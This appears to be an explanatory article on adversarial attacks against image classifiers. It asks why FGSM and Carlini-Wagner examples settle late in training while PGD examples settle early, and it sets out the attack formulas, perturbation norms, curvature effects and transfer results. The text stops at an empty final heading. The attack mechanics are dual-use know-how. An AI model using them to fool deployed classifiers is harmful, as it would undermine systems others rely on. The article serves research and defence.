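# Why adversarial examples from PGD and AutoAttack differ in difficulty from those of FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks

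## Adversarial examples and the measurement of difficulty

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The standard example is a photograph whose pixel values have been changed by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a neural network that labelled the original "dog" labels the altered copy "cat". Researchers call the change a perturbation and a procedure for finding one an attack. Dozens of attacks exist, and the examples they produce are not interchangeable, even when they all fool the same classifier.

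*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2021) measured how late in training a classifier settles on its label for an input, a quantity it called the hardness degree. The classifier settled late on most examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but on few from AutoAttack and almost none from projected gradient descent (PGD). "Size", "margin" and especially "hard" each have several meanings in this literature, so they need to be defined before this difference can be explained.

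### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird, cat and deer. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value apiece, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually put on a scale from 0 to 1. For every class the network produces a raw score, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. A function named softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

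p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the predicted label, but it obscures how far the top logit is ahead. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, and its exponential is the ratio between the two highest probabilities. A margin of 1 makes the top class 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. At a margin of 16, the ratio is about nine million, and the top probability rounds to 1.00, as it would if the margin doubled. The margin is therefore a better measure than the top probability of how strongly a classifier favors its label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

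Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true label y. This loss is close to zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls toward 0. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to change the pixels so that the loss increases. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

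Gradients can also be used to estimate an input's distance from the decision boundary. Suppose the top logit exceeds a rival by a margin of 6, and the gradient of that margin with respect to the input has length 12. Moving the input a distance d in the steepest direction reduces the margin by roughly 12d, so the boundary is about 0.5 away. With ten classes, the estimate is the smallest of the distances calculated for the nine rivals. This method treats the network as linear, and the estimate gets worse as the distance grows. Two images with the same margin can be at very different distances from the boundary if the logits change more steeply around one of them.

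### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An untargeted adversarial example is made by adding a small perturbation δ to an image x that the classifier labels correctly as y, so that the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y. Every pixel value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the classifier's parameters and therefore compute the input gradient exactly, whereas a black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs.

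Two measures of the size of a perturbation δ are in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one of the 3,072 values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives 0.5 under both norms. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01, fifty times smaller, and an L2 norm of 0.55, slightly larger.

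Many attacks fix an L-infinity limit, epsilon, and search within it. If no value may change by more than epsilon, the sum of squares is at most 3,072 × epsilon², and so

L2 norm of δ ≤ √3072 × epsilon ≈ 55.4 × epsilon

A common choice on CIFAR-10 is an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.031, which allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74. A perturbation reaches that maximum only if it changes every value by the full epsilon. If it changed half the values by epsilon and left the rest alone, its L2 norm would be 39.2 × epsilon, or about 1.23. The reverse conversion is much looser, since an L2 norm of 0.5 is compatible with an L-infinity norm anywhere between 0.009 and 0.5. So when one attack limits the L-infinity norm and another minimises the L2 norm, finding out which makes the larger changes requires measuring the perturbations as well as knowing the attacks' settings.

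The size of a perturbation also does not determine how far past the decision boundary it carries an image. That distance also depends on how close the image was to the boundary to begin with and how well the attacker chose the direction. An adversarial example's depth past the boundary is the margin with which it receives its wrong label.

### The hardness degree

Training proceeds in epochs, each one a full pass through the training images. Save a copy of the network, a checkpoint, at the end of every epoch, and number the T copies f_0 to f_(T−1). The hardness degree of an input x is

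h(x) = the smallest i for which f_i(x) = f_(i+1)(x) = … = f_(T−1)(x)

where f_i(x) stands for the label that checkpoint i predicts. In words, it is the index of the first checkpoint from which the predicted label no longer changes. If five checkpoints predict cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, the last change comes at checkpoint 3 (counting from 0), and the degree is 3. A few variations on that case bring out what the definition ignores.

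| Predictions, checkpoints 0 to 4 | True label | Hardness degree | Changes of label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, cat, dog, dog | dog | 3 | 3 | right |
| cat, dog, cat, dog, dog | cat | 3 | 3 | wrong |
| cat, cat, cat, dog, dog | dog | 3 | 1 | right |
| horse, horse, horse, horse, horse | deer | 0 | 0 | wrong |

The measure does not use the true label, so a company can apply it to queries from strangers, for which it has no true labels. But it also means that a deer that every checkpoint classifies as a horse has degree 0 and counts as perfectly "easy", though the classifier is always wrong about it. The measure also ignores every change in the predicted label before the last one, so an input whose label flips constantly scores the same as one whose label changes once, if their last changes come at the same epoch.

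Suppose an attacker builds an adversarial example against the final checkpoint, so that f_(T−1) gives it the wrong label "cat". Its hardness degree is low only if nearly all the earlier checkpoints also label it "cat", including ones from early in training whose parameters were quite different. A high degree means that the example's success depends on something the network acquired late in training. Researchers say an example transfers when it is made on one model and fools another, so the hardness degree of an adversarial example measures how well it transfers to earlier versions of the same network.

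### What the measure captures on natural images

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that classifiers make more errors on ordinary photographs with high hardness degrees, as the name suggests. They also compared the degrees that different network architectures gave to CIFAR-10 images and found correlations between 0.765 and 0.784. The measure therefore reflects something about both the image and the network, since correlations of that size leave about 40 percent of the variation in one network's degrees unexplained by another's.

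Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) used almost the same measure in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, calling it "iteration learned". They counted training iterations instead of epochs, and they too compared each prediction with the network's final label rather than the true one. Their main interest was a second measure, prediction depth, which applies the same idea to the layers of a trained network. After each layer, they found the 30 training images whose internal representations were nearest to that of the image being tested, and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final label. When an image has a low prediction depth, the network has in effect determined its label after a few layers.

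In every combination of three architectures and four datasets, with 250 networks trained for each, predictions for images with low prediction depth also tended to settle early in training. Across 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a test image's average prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with its margin and −0.69 with its estimated distance to the decision boundary.

This suggests that the classifier has large margins on inputs that settle early, which matters a good deal for adversarial examples. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because two correlations don't guarantee a third. If depth had a correlation of 0.7 with settling time and −0.7 with margin, settling time and margin could still be uncorrelated. Baldock and colleagues also trained one network with a loss and an optimiser that do not encourage large margins. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the network sorted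 images into classes only in its last layers. But accuracy on the two-class task also fell, from 87.6 to 69.5 percent, so the margins were not the only thing that changed.

More direct support comes from *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand et al., 2024), which computed a range of difficulty scores for the CIFAR-10 training images over 40 training runs. One score was the point in training after which the network always classifies an image correctly, which is the hardness degree measured against the true label. Another was the gap between the probability of the true class and that of the most probable other class, averaged over training. When averaged over runs, all the scores had rank correlations above 0.6 with one another, and a single shared direction accounted for about 85 percent of their variation. The choice of score therefore makes only a modest difference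 for natural images with correct labels. The comparison excluded adversarial perturbations, so this may not hold for adversarial examples.

They also found that difficulty scores are noisy. When they averaged each score over five runs and compared the ranking with that from another five, the median image's rank shifted by 3 to 10 percent of the dataset size, depending on the score, and some images moved much further. Changing the architecture shifted the difficulty of many images by more than chance would explain, and scores on only eight images were enough to tell two architectures apart. A hardness degree comes from one run, so it is not very reliable for an individual image.

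Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, ran into the same problem while trying to make a classifier abstain on inputs it was likely to get wrong. They looked for signs of error in the classifier's checkpoints. On test images that the final network misclassified, earlier checkpoints disagreed with the final label more, and for longer. Their first score used only the last checkpoint that disagreed, which is in effect the hardness degree. Their second score averaged over all the disagreements, weighted by when each occurred, and did consistently better. On CIFAR-10, using the second score to abstain on a tenth of the test images reduced the error rate from 6.07 percent to 1.83 percent. The usual method, which abstains where the top probability is low, reduced it to 2.78 percent. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*,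 prefers a sum over all disagreements because the exact time of the last one varies a lot between training runs.

Hardness degrees can still be used to compare attacks. The comparison uses the difficulty profile, which is the histogram of degrees over a set of inputs, and errors that vary from input to input largely cancel in a histogram, but errors that a training run introduces across all inputs at once remain. For instance, a sudden cut in the learning rate can make many labels change at the same epoch. A degree of 40 may therefore mean different things in different training runs, which is why Baldock and colleagues rescaled their settling times before comparing networks.

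Recent work has tended to move away from single scores. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of why vision networks fail on scientific images, averages several measures, on the grounds that any one of them may reflect membership of some subgroup of the data rather than difficulty. That seems sensible as protection against bias, but it helps less against noise. When Kwok and colleagues combined their scores, the rankings remained about as unstable from run to run as before. The remedy for that is more training runs, which take a lot of compute.

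In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images. In their simplified two-class model, a hard example is one that lies near the decision boundary. They proved that, under certain conditions, a perturbation of a given size raises the difficulty of a hard example more than that of an easy one. For example, suppose one input lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary and another at 4, and a perturbation moves each closer by 1. The model's error, which is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the correct class, rises from 0.27 to 0.50 on the first input. On the second it rises from 0.018 to 0.047, about one-eighth as much.

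Real networks followed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 0, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255) and tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images. As the limit rose, the average error barely changed on the easy images but climbed steeply on the hard ones. Their networks were trained on the perturbed images, so the result does not carry over directly to a classifier that is exposed to perturbations only after training. Still, it shows that the effect of a given perturbation size depends heavily on how hard the image was to begin with.

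### Three senses of "hard"

Much of the confusion about hard adversarial examples comes from sliding between different meanings of the word.

The hardness degree measures difficulty by how late an example's predicted label settles, whether or not that label is correct.

Whether an image is **hard to classify correctly** depends on its true label. For natural images, this sense of difficulty overlaps with the first, so a measure that ignores the true label can still predict errors. But the two senses differ systematically for some images. Baldock and colleagues identified a group that "look like a different class", for which the network reaches a clear decision in its early layers, different training runs agree on that decision, and it is nearly always wrong. Typical examples were birds in flight against a blue sky, which the networks classified as airplanes. They also found images for which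 the early layers favor the right class but the later layers do not. For the 100 most extreme of these, a vote taken at the fourth layer was right 98 percent of the time, while the complete network was right only 25 percent of the time. Both groups are hard to classify correctly, but only the first produces quick and stable decisions.

Some researchers define hardness almost as the reverse of the hardness degree. *D2ACE* (2026), a method for selecting training data when each item can carry several labels, observes that predictions tend to flip back and forth for items with faulty labels but stay wrong for long stretches for truly difficult items. Its hardness score therefore gives more weight to steady errors and less to flips. An image that a network misread in the same way from the first epoch to the last would rank near the top on that score but have a hardness degree of 0.

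Measuring the difficulty of adversarial examples requires something other than error rates. Every successful adversarial example is misclassified by definition, so error rates cannot distinguish those produced by one attack from those produced by another. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that examples from PGD are mostly easy, by which they mean that the classifier reaches its wrong prediction early and keeps it, much as it does with the birds that look like airplanes.

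How hard an adversarial example is to detect depends on the detector as much as on the example. A detector that flags low margins will tend to miss examples that lie deep past the boundary, and one that flags late settling will miss those that settle early. A single input with a high hardness degree is unremarkable, because some natural photographs have high degrees as well, but a long run of them from one user is suspicious. A user whose queries are all "easy", settling in the first few epochs, can also stand out, because ordinary photographs produce a mixture of early and late settling.

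## FGSM: one large step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method as a cheap way to make adversarial examples in bulk. The attack computes the gradient of the loss L at the original image once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss:

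x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The sign is +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for a zero entry. If the step takes a value outside the range 0 to 1, the attacker resets it to the nearer end.

### Why the sign of the gradient

If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, with gradient g, a perturbation δ would change it by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where each term involves a single pixel value. If no value may move by more than epsilon, each term is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), so no perturbation within the limit raises the loss more than the sign step. For example, with three pixel values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and an epsilon of 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by 0.062. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.1, raises it by 0.052.

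The gain adds up over thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, the sign step changes its output by εmn, which grows with n even though epsilon stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.02 and an epsilon of 0.1, the output changes by about 6. They tested the attack on logistic regression, a linear model for which the sign step is exactly optimal. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 raised the model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

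This argument applies only when the limit is on the L-infinity norm. Under an L2 limit, the best step on a linear loss follows the gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, such a step raises the loss about 25 percent more than a sign step of the same L2 length. FGSM therefore requires a larger L2 change than a gradient step to raise the loss by the same amount.

### The size of the step in the hardness experiment

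In *Hardness of Samples Is All You Need*, the first version of the HODA paper, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and saved 100 checkpoints. They used each of the four attacks to make adversarial examples on the last checkpoint, then computed the examples' hardness degrees. Their guess was that size explains the difference between the attacks, with larger perturbations making examples settle later. In this hardness experiment, they ran FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 (25.5/255), which is 3.2 times the limit of 8/255 that they set for PGD and AutoAttack. FGSM moves every value by the full epsilon, so before clipping its perturbation has the largest L2 norm that epsilon allows, about 5.5, compared with at most 1.74 for PGD. Even if clipping had cancelled the change in half of the pixel values, FGSM's norm would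 have been 3.9, more than twice PGD's maximum. FGSM's perturbations were therefore larger than PGD's, as they must be for the size explanation to hold.

The step also has the same length for every image, because taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude and the step doesn't depend on the distance to the decision boundary. An image whose label would change after a step of 0.005 still gets a step of 0.1, twenty times as long.

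### What curvature does to a long step

A real network is not linear, so its gradient changes along the way. Define the true class's lead as its logit minus the highest rival logit, so that the classifier mislabels the image when the lead is negative. Suppose that after a sign step of size t the lead is

1 − 60t + 520t²

The gradient at the start captures only the first two terms, which predict a lead of −5 at t = 0.1. The actual lead falls to −0.37 at t = 8/255, reaches a minimum of −0.73 near t = 0.058, and then rises to +0.2 at t = 0.1. A step of 8/255 therefore fools this classifier, but a step of 0.1 goes past the misclassified region to a point where the classifier gives the original label again.

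The second-order term in the loss, which FGSM ignores, matters more as the step grows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, noted that the error of the linear approximation shrinks with the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 0.1 multiplies the predicted change in loss by 3.2 but the leading error term by about 10.

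Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how fast the gradient changes along the straight line from an image to its FGSM example. The networks they studied are linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and the gradient jumps at the borders between regions. They computed exactly where the line crosses these borders. It crossed many of them, typically more than a line toward a random perturbation of the same size did. On average, the gradient at the start differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250 percent.

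Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the linear account of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption. They seem to be right about the networks, but that doesn't mean FGSM should fail. The loss rises wherever the step direction has a positive dot product with the local gradient, which is a much weaker condition than a constant gradient.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that curvature limits a single step. It reports two attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The first is a targeted variant of FGSM that steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The second is an iterative version with the same target and the same limit, which takes steps of 1/255 and recomputes the gradient after each. The table gives the percentage of images that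 the network still classified correctly.

| Epsilon (in units of 1/255) | One step | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 27.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 29.5 | 0.7 |

FGSM did no better when the perturbation limit rose above 4/255 and did slightly worse at 16/255, whereas the iterative attack kept improving. Successful perturbations existed within the limit, but the gradient at the starting point did not lead to them.

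Andriushchenko and Flammarion documented a more extreme case while training networks on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 8/255. For about 22 epochs, FGSM was nearly as good an attack as PGD on these networks, with PGD's average loss never more than 5 percent above FGSM's. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent and accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero. The gradients at nearby points no longer pointed in similar directions. The network had become so curved around its inputs that one step usually failed to find a successful perturbation, although one existed within the same limit for every image.

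### The attempts that failed

FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues on 84.3 percent of attempts, while PGD fooled it every time. PGD's perturbation limit of 8/255 is smaller than FGSM's limit of 0.1, so a successful perturbation existed within FGSM's limit for every image on which FGSM failed. On those images, FGSM's step must have gone in the wrong direction, or in a good direction but too far. Retrying them with shorter steps in the same direction would separate the two cases, since the shorter steps would succeed only where the original step went too far.

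On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, only 3 percent of attempts failed. The classifier was less accurate even before the attack, and a misdirected step could land in any of 99 wrong classes instead of 9.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues describe the difficulty profile as covering 10,000 examples made from 10,000 test images, which suggests that it includes roughly 1,570 inputs that kept their correct label and so are not adversarial examples. These are too few to explain why most FGSM inputs settled late, but they could make the late part of the histogram somewhat too large or too small.

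Curvature might also make the successful examples settle late in training. FGSM's long straight step ends at a point where the attack did not compute the gradient, and the label there may depend on details of the network that keep changing during training. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient along the way and corrects its course toward higher loss. This mechanism is plausible but needs checking against existing findings on the confidence and transfer of FGSM examples.

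### Success, confidence and transfer as epsilon grows

Most systematic measurements of FGSM date from 2014 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. They remain relevant here because the hardness experiment used the same kind of network.

Increasing epsilon has little effect on FGSM's success rate over a wide range. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), FGSM halved Inception v3's accuracy at an epsilon of 2/255. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32/255 and fell nearly to zero only at 128/255, where the perturbation makes the image unrecognisable to people too. The paper's iterative version of FGSM was more effective at every epsilon below 48/255. The hardness experiment's epsilon of 25.5/255 would fall on the flat part of that curve, though the curve may look different for CIFAR images, which are much smaller.

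Later results on small images show the same ranking with narrower gaps. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) attacked an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and reported success rates of 95.1 percent for FGSM and 99.3 percent for PGD. On 32-pixel celebrity images, the rates were 78.6 and 90.9 percent. They did not state FGSM's epsilon, so these figures show only that FGSM tends to fail more often than PGD.

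When FGSM succeeds, the classifier is often very confident in its wrong label. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 87 percent with an epsilon of 0.1, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 percent. Because they had rescaled the images, their 0.1 is closer to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that as epsilon increased for one handwritten digit, the logits changed almost linearly, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of epsilon, and the predictions grew more extreme. If most images behaved like that digit, FGSM examples at 0.1 would lie far past the decision boundary, so closeness to the boundary could not explain why they settle late. But one digit is weak evidence, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did not report margins.

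Transfer is the closest measure to the hardness degree that researchers have tested across many values of epsilon, and the results count against the size explanation. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made FGSM examples on a pair of ImageNet networks and tested them on a range of models, including the source. The average success rate was 49 percent at 10/255, 63 percent at 20/255, 71 percent at 30/255 and 90 percent at 70/255. Kurakin and colleagues also found that transfer rises with epsilon for both single-step and iterative attacks. If a larger perturbation fools more networks, it would probably also fool more of a network's earlier checkpoints, and so settle earlier.

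It is less clear whether FGSM transfers better than iterative attacks. With an epsilon of 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues took the examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 and tried them on a second copy trained from a different random start. FGSM's examples fooled the second copy 56 percent of the time, and the iterative version's did so 46 percent of the time. But FGSM had fooled the first copy on fewer images, presumably the more vulnerable ones. When they counted every image, including those where the attack had failed on the first copy, the second copy's error rates were almost identical, at 52 and 51 percent. Petrov and Hospedales found that the iterative attack transferred better, at 70 percent against FGSM's 63 percent with an epsilon of 20/255. They ran it for 100 steps and trimmed the result to the limit afterwards, so the two comparisons also differ in method.

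Examples that transfer well can also settle late. This may be partly because any wrong label counts as a success in transfer studies, while the hardness degree requires the same wrong label at every later checkpoint. An example that one checkpoint labels "frog" and the next labels "ship" has fooled both, but its label has not settled. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the errors of different models on FGSM examples of handwritten digits. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The deep network and a model of a very different type did so in 54.3 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

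Late flickers also have a large effect on the degree, because only the last change of label counts. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues call an example hard if its degree is above 70. In a run of 100 checkpoints, that happens if any of the 29 checkpoints numbered 70 to 98 gives a label other than the final one. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of this, 44 percent of examples would have a degree above 70. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a small amount of late instability is enough to make an example "hard", even if nearly every checkpoint gives it the same wrong label.

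Recent work has added little on FGSM itself, because researchers tend to test current models with stronger attacks. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD at several perturbation levels on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images. Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly at the higher levels, so the effect of a given perturbation size depends on the model as well as the attack.

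### What the size explanation predicts at 8/255

If FGSM examples are hard because their perturbations are large, reducing epsilon from 0.1 to 8/255 should make most of them easy. Their perturbations could then be no larger than PGD's maximum, and their difficulty profile should resemble PGD's. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did not test this, because they ran FGSM only at 0.1, and the transfer studies did not compute hardness degrees.

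If FGSM's examples stayed hard at a limit of 8/255, that would be strong evidence against the size explanation. If they became easy, the result would be harder to interpret, because a shorter step also suffers less from curvature. Running PGD with a limit of 0.1 would help separate the two explanations. PGD's examples should become hard at that limit if size alone makes examples hard, but stay mostly easy if the cause is FGSM's single uncorrected step. All four combinations of attack and limit could use the same saved checkpoints, so the comparison would require no new training.

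## Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that alters the label

FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation and leaves largely to chance how far the image moves past the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the image across the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the attack to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. The paper gives versions for three norms, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used the L2 version. They guess that its examples settle late because its perturbations are larger than PGD's, which is surprising because the attack minimises perturbation size.

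### The objective

The attacker wants the smallest δ for which the classifier mislabels x + δ. A label changes abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the requirement of a wrong label with a penalty, and minimised

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm and the constant c sets the weight of the penalty. For an untargeted attack, the penalty is

f(x') = max( z_y(x') − max_{i≠y} z_i(x'), −κ )

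The difference inside the brackets is the true class's lead. When the parameter κ (kappa) is zero, the penalty equals this lead while the classifier is right and is zero once the classifier is wrong.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties, and the worst produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. Penalties based on probabilities did badly because no single value of c suited the whole search. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the probabilities barely change at first and then change very fast. For one such penalty, the gradient averaged about a millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search was therefore some 500,000 times too large near the boundary, where the penalty far outweighed the size term. Logits change almost linearly along the same line, so a single c can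 balance size and penalty throughout, which is why the attack uses them.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Instead of adjusting a pixel value directly, the attack adjusts an unrestricted number w and sets the pixel value to

x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel value. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 2 gives 0.98 and w = 5 gives 0.99995. Resetting out-of-range values to the nearest valid value, as FGSM does, can leave a long search stuck. Once a value has gone well past 1, small changes to it don't affect the image, so its gradient is zero and can't move it back.

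### The search over c

Take the earlier example of an image whose top logit leads by 6, where the gradient of the lead has length 12 and the boundary is 0.5 away. If the network were linear, moving a distance d in the steepest direction would give an objective of

d² + c · max(6 − 12d, 0)

Before the boundary, the two terms balance at d = 6c. With c = 0.05, the search stops at a distance of 0.3, where the true class still leads by 2.4, so the attack fails. With c = 0.083, it just reaches the boundary. Any larger c gives the same answer, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and moving farther only increases the size term.

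On real networks, a large c can make the search end at a needlessly large perturbation, because the first steps follow whichever direction reduces the lead fastest, with little regard to size. The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values gave larger perturbations. Taking the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5 percent of the best one 70 percent of the time.

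The attack takes a lot of computation. For each image, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps in total. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019) describes the attack as the state of the art for small L2 perturbations but notes that it needs many iterations.

### Kappa and depth past the boundary

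κ sets how far past the decision boundary the finished example lies. At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the wrong class's score equals the true class's, so the best solution is on the boundary. In practice, the saved example has a small margin in favor of the wrong label, because an exact tie does not count as a success and the steps have finite length. In the example above, the classifier originally gave the true class about 400 times the probability of its nearest rival, but after the attack the two probabilities are almost equal.

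With a positive κ, the penalty keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ. A larger lead requires a larger perturbation. In the linear example, the distance becomes (6 + κ)/12, which is 0.5 at κ = 0, 1.0 at κ = 6 and 2.2 at κ = 20.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran the attack with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library whose default κ is zero, and did not list κ among the settings they changed. If their searches had finished, their examples would lie just past the boundary.

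### How large the perturbations are

Carlini and Wagner measured the L2 norm of their perturbations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their targeted attacks succeeded every time, and they reported the average norm for the easiest wrong class to reach, a randomly chosen one, and the hardest.

| Target class | Ordinary network | Network trained with defensive distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 |
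| Random | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 0.51 | 0.92 |

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the "easiest" row applies. Its figure for the ordinary network is somewhat too low, because that network was only 80 percent accurate and the images it already misclassified needed no change. If a fifth of the images counted as zero, the average for the rest was about 0.21.

PGD's maximum L2 norm of 1.74 is eight times the Carlini-Wagner figure of 0.21, and FGSM's 5.5 is 26 times that figure. PGD's actual perturbations may be smaller than their maximum, but they are very unlikely to be eight times smaller. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.21 could change only 45 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255, whereas PGD changes nearly every value at every step.

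These norms come from a small network that was weak even in 2016, while the ResNet-18 in the hardness experiment was 94.4 percent accurate, so the distance to the boundary could well differ between the two. But the difference would have to be enormous to reverse the ranking. Even the hardest targets on the distilled network needed only about half of PGD's maximum norm, and on Inception v3, whose inputs have 268,203 values, the untargeted attack needed an average norm of 0.32.

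A full run of the Carlini-Wagner attack should therefore produce the smallest perturbations of the four attacks, yet its examples were among the hardest, which is the opposite of what the size explanation predicts.

### What a shortened run could change

In the hardness experiment, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues allowed only five iterations for each of five values of c, or 25 iterations instead of the 200,000 in a full run. The toolbox's defaults are also low, at ten iterations for each of ten values. Its iterations do more work than the original ones because each includes a line search, which tries several step lengths by halving or doubling the step up to five times, but 25 iterations is still very few.

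The success rates suggest that it was too few. The attack has no size limit, so a complete run should fool an undefended classifier on almost every image, but Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report success rates of 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97.8 percent on CIFAR-100. If the search ended too early to fool the classifier on one CIFAR-10 image in eleven, it probably also ended before shrinking the perturbation on many images where it succeeded. The size explanation is most plausible here, since an unfinished perturbation could in principle be large.

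The objective itself limits how large. At the start δ is zero, so the objective equals c times the true class's lead. Provided the line search accepts only steps that lower the objective, the squared L2 norm can never exceed that starting value:

‖δ‖ ≤ √(c × lead)

The toolbox starts with c at 0.01 and doubles it after each failed attempt until one succeeds, so c can reach at most 0.16 in five attempts.

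| Attempt | c | Largest possible L2 norm, lead of 10 | Largest possible L2 norm, lead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.26 | 1.79 |

Only the last entry exceeds 1.74, and all are well below FGSM's 5.5. Many images probably never needed the later attempts. On a linear classifier, an image with a lead of 10 and a boundary 0.21 away requires a c of about 0.009, so the first value would suffice if five iterations were enough to reach the boundary. The shortened run may well have left perturbations several times larger than necessary, but it seems unlikely to have made them larger than PGD's on average. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did not report the norms, but anyone with the saved examples could compute them in seconds.

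A short run also makes the depth of the examples less certain. An unfinished perturbation can be too large because it overshot the boundary, which makes the example deeper than κ = 0 would suggest. But the example may still be shallow if the excess comes from the search taking an indirect path. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the margins as well as the norms.

As with FGSM, the difficulty profile probably includes failed attempts. When the toolbox finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, so roughly 900 of the CIFAR-10 inputs would be unaltered photographs. Most CIFAR-10 photographs settle early, so removing these inputs would probably make the Carlini-Wagner examples look even harder.

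### How much implementations differ

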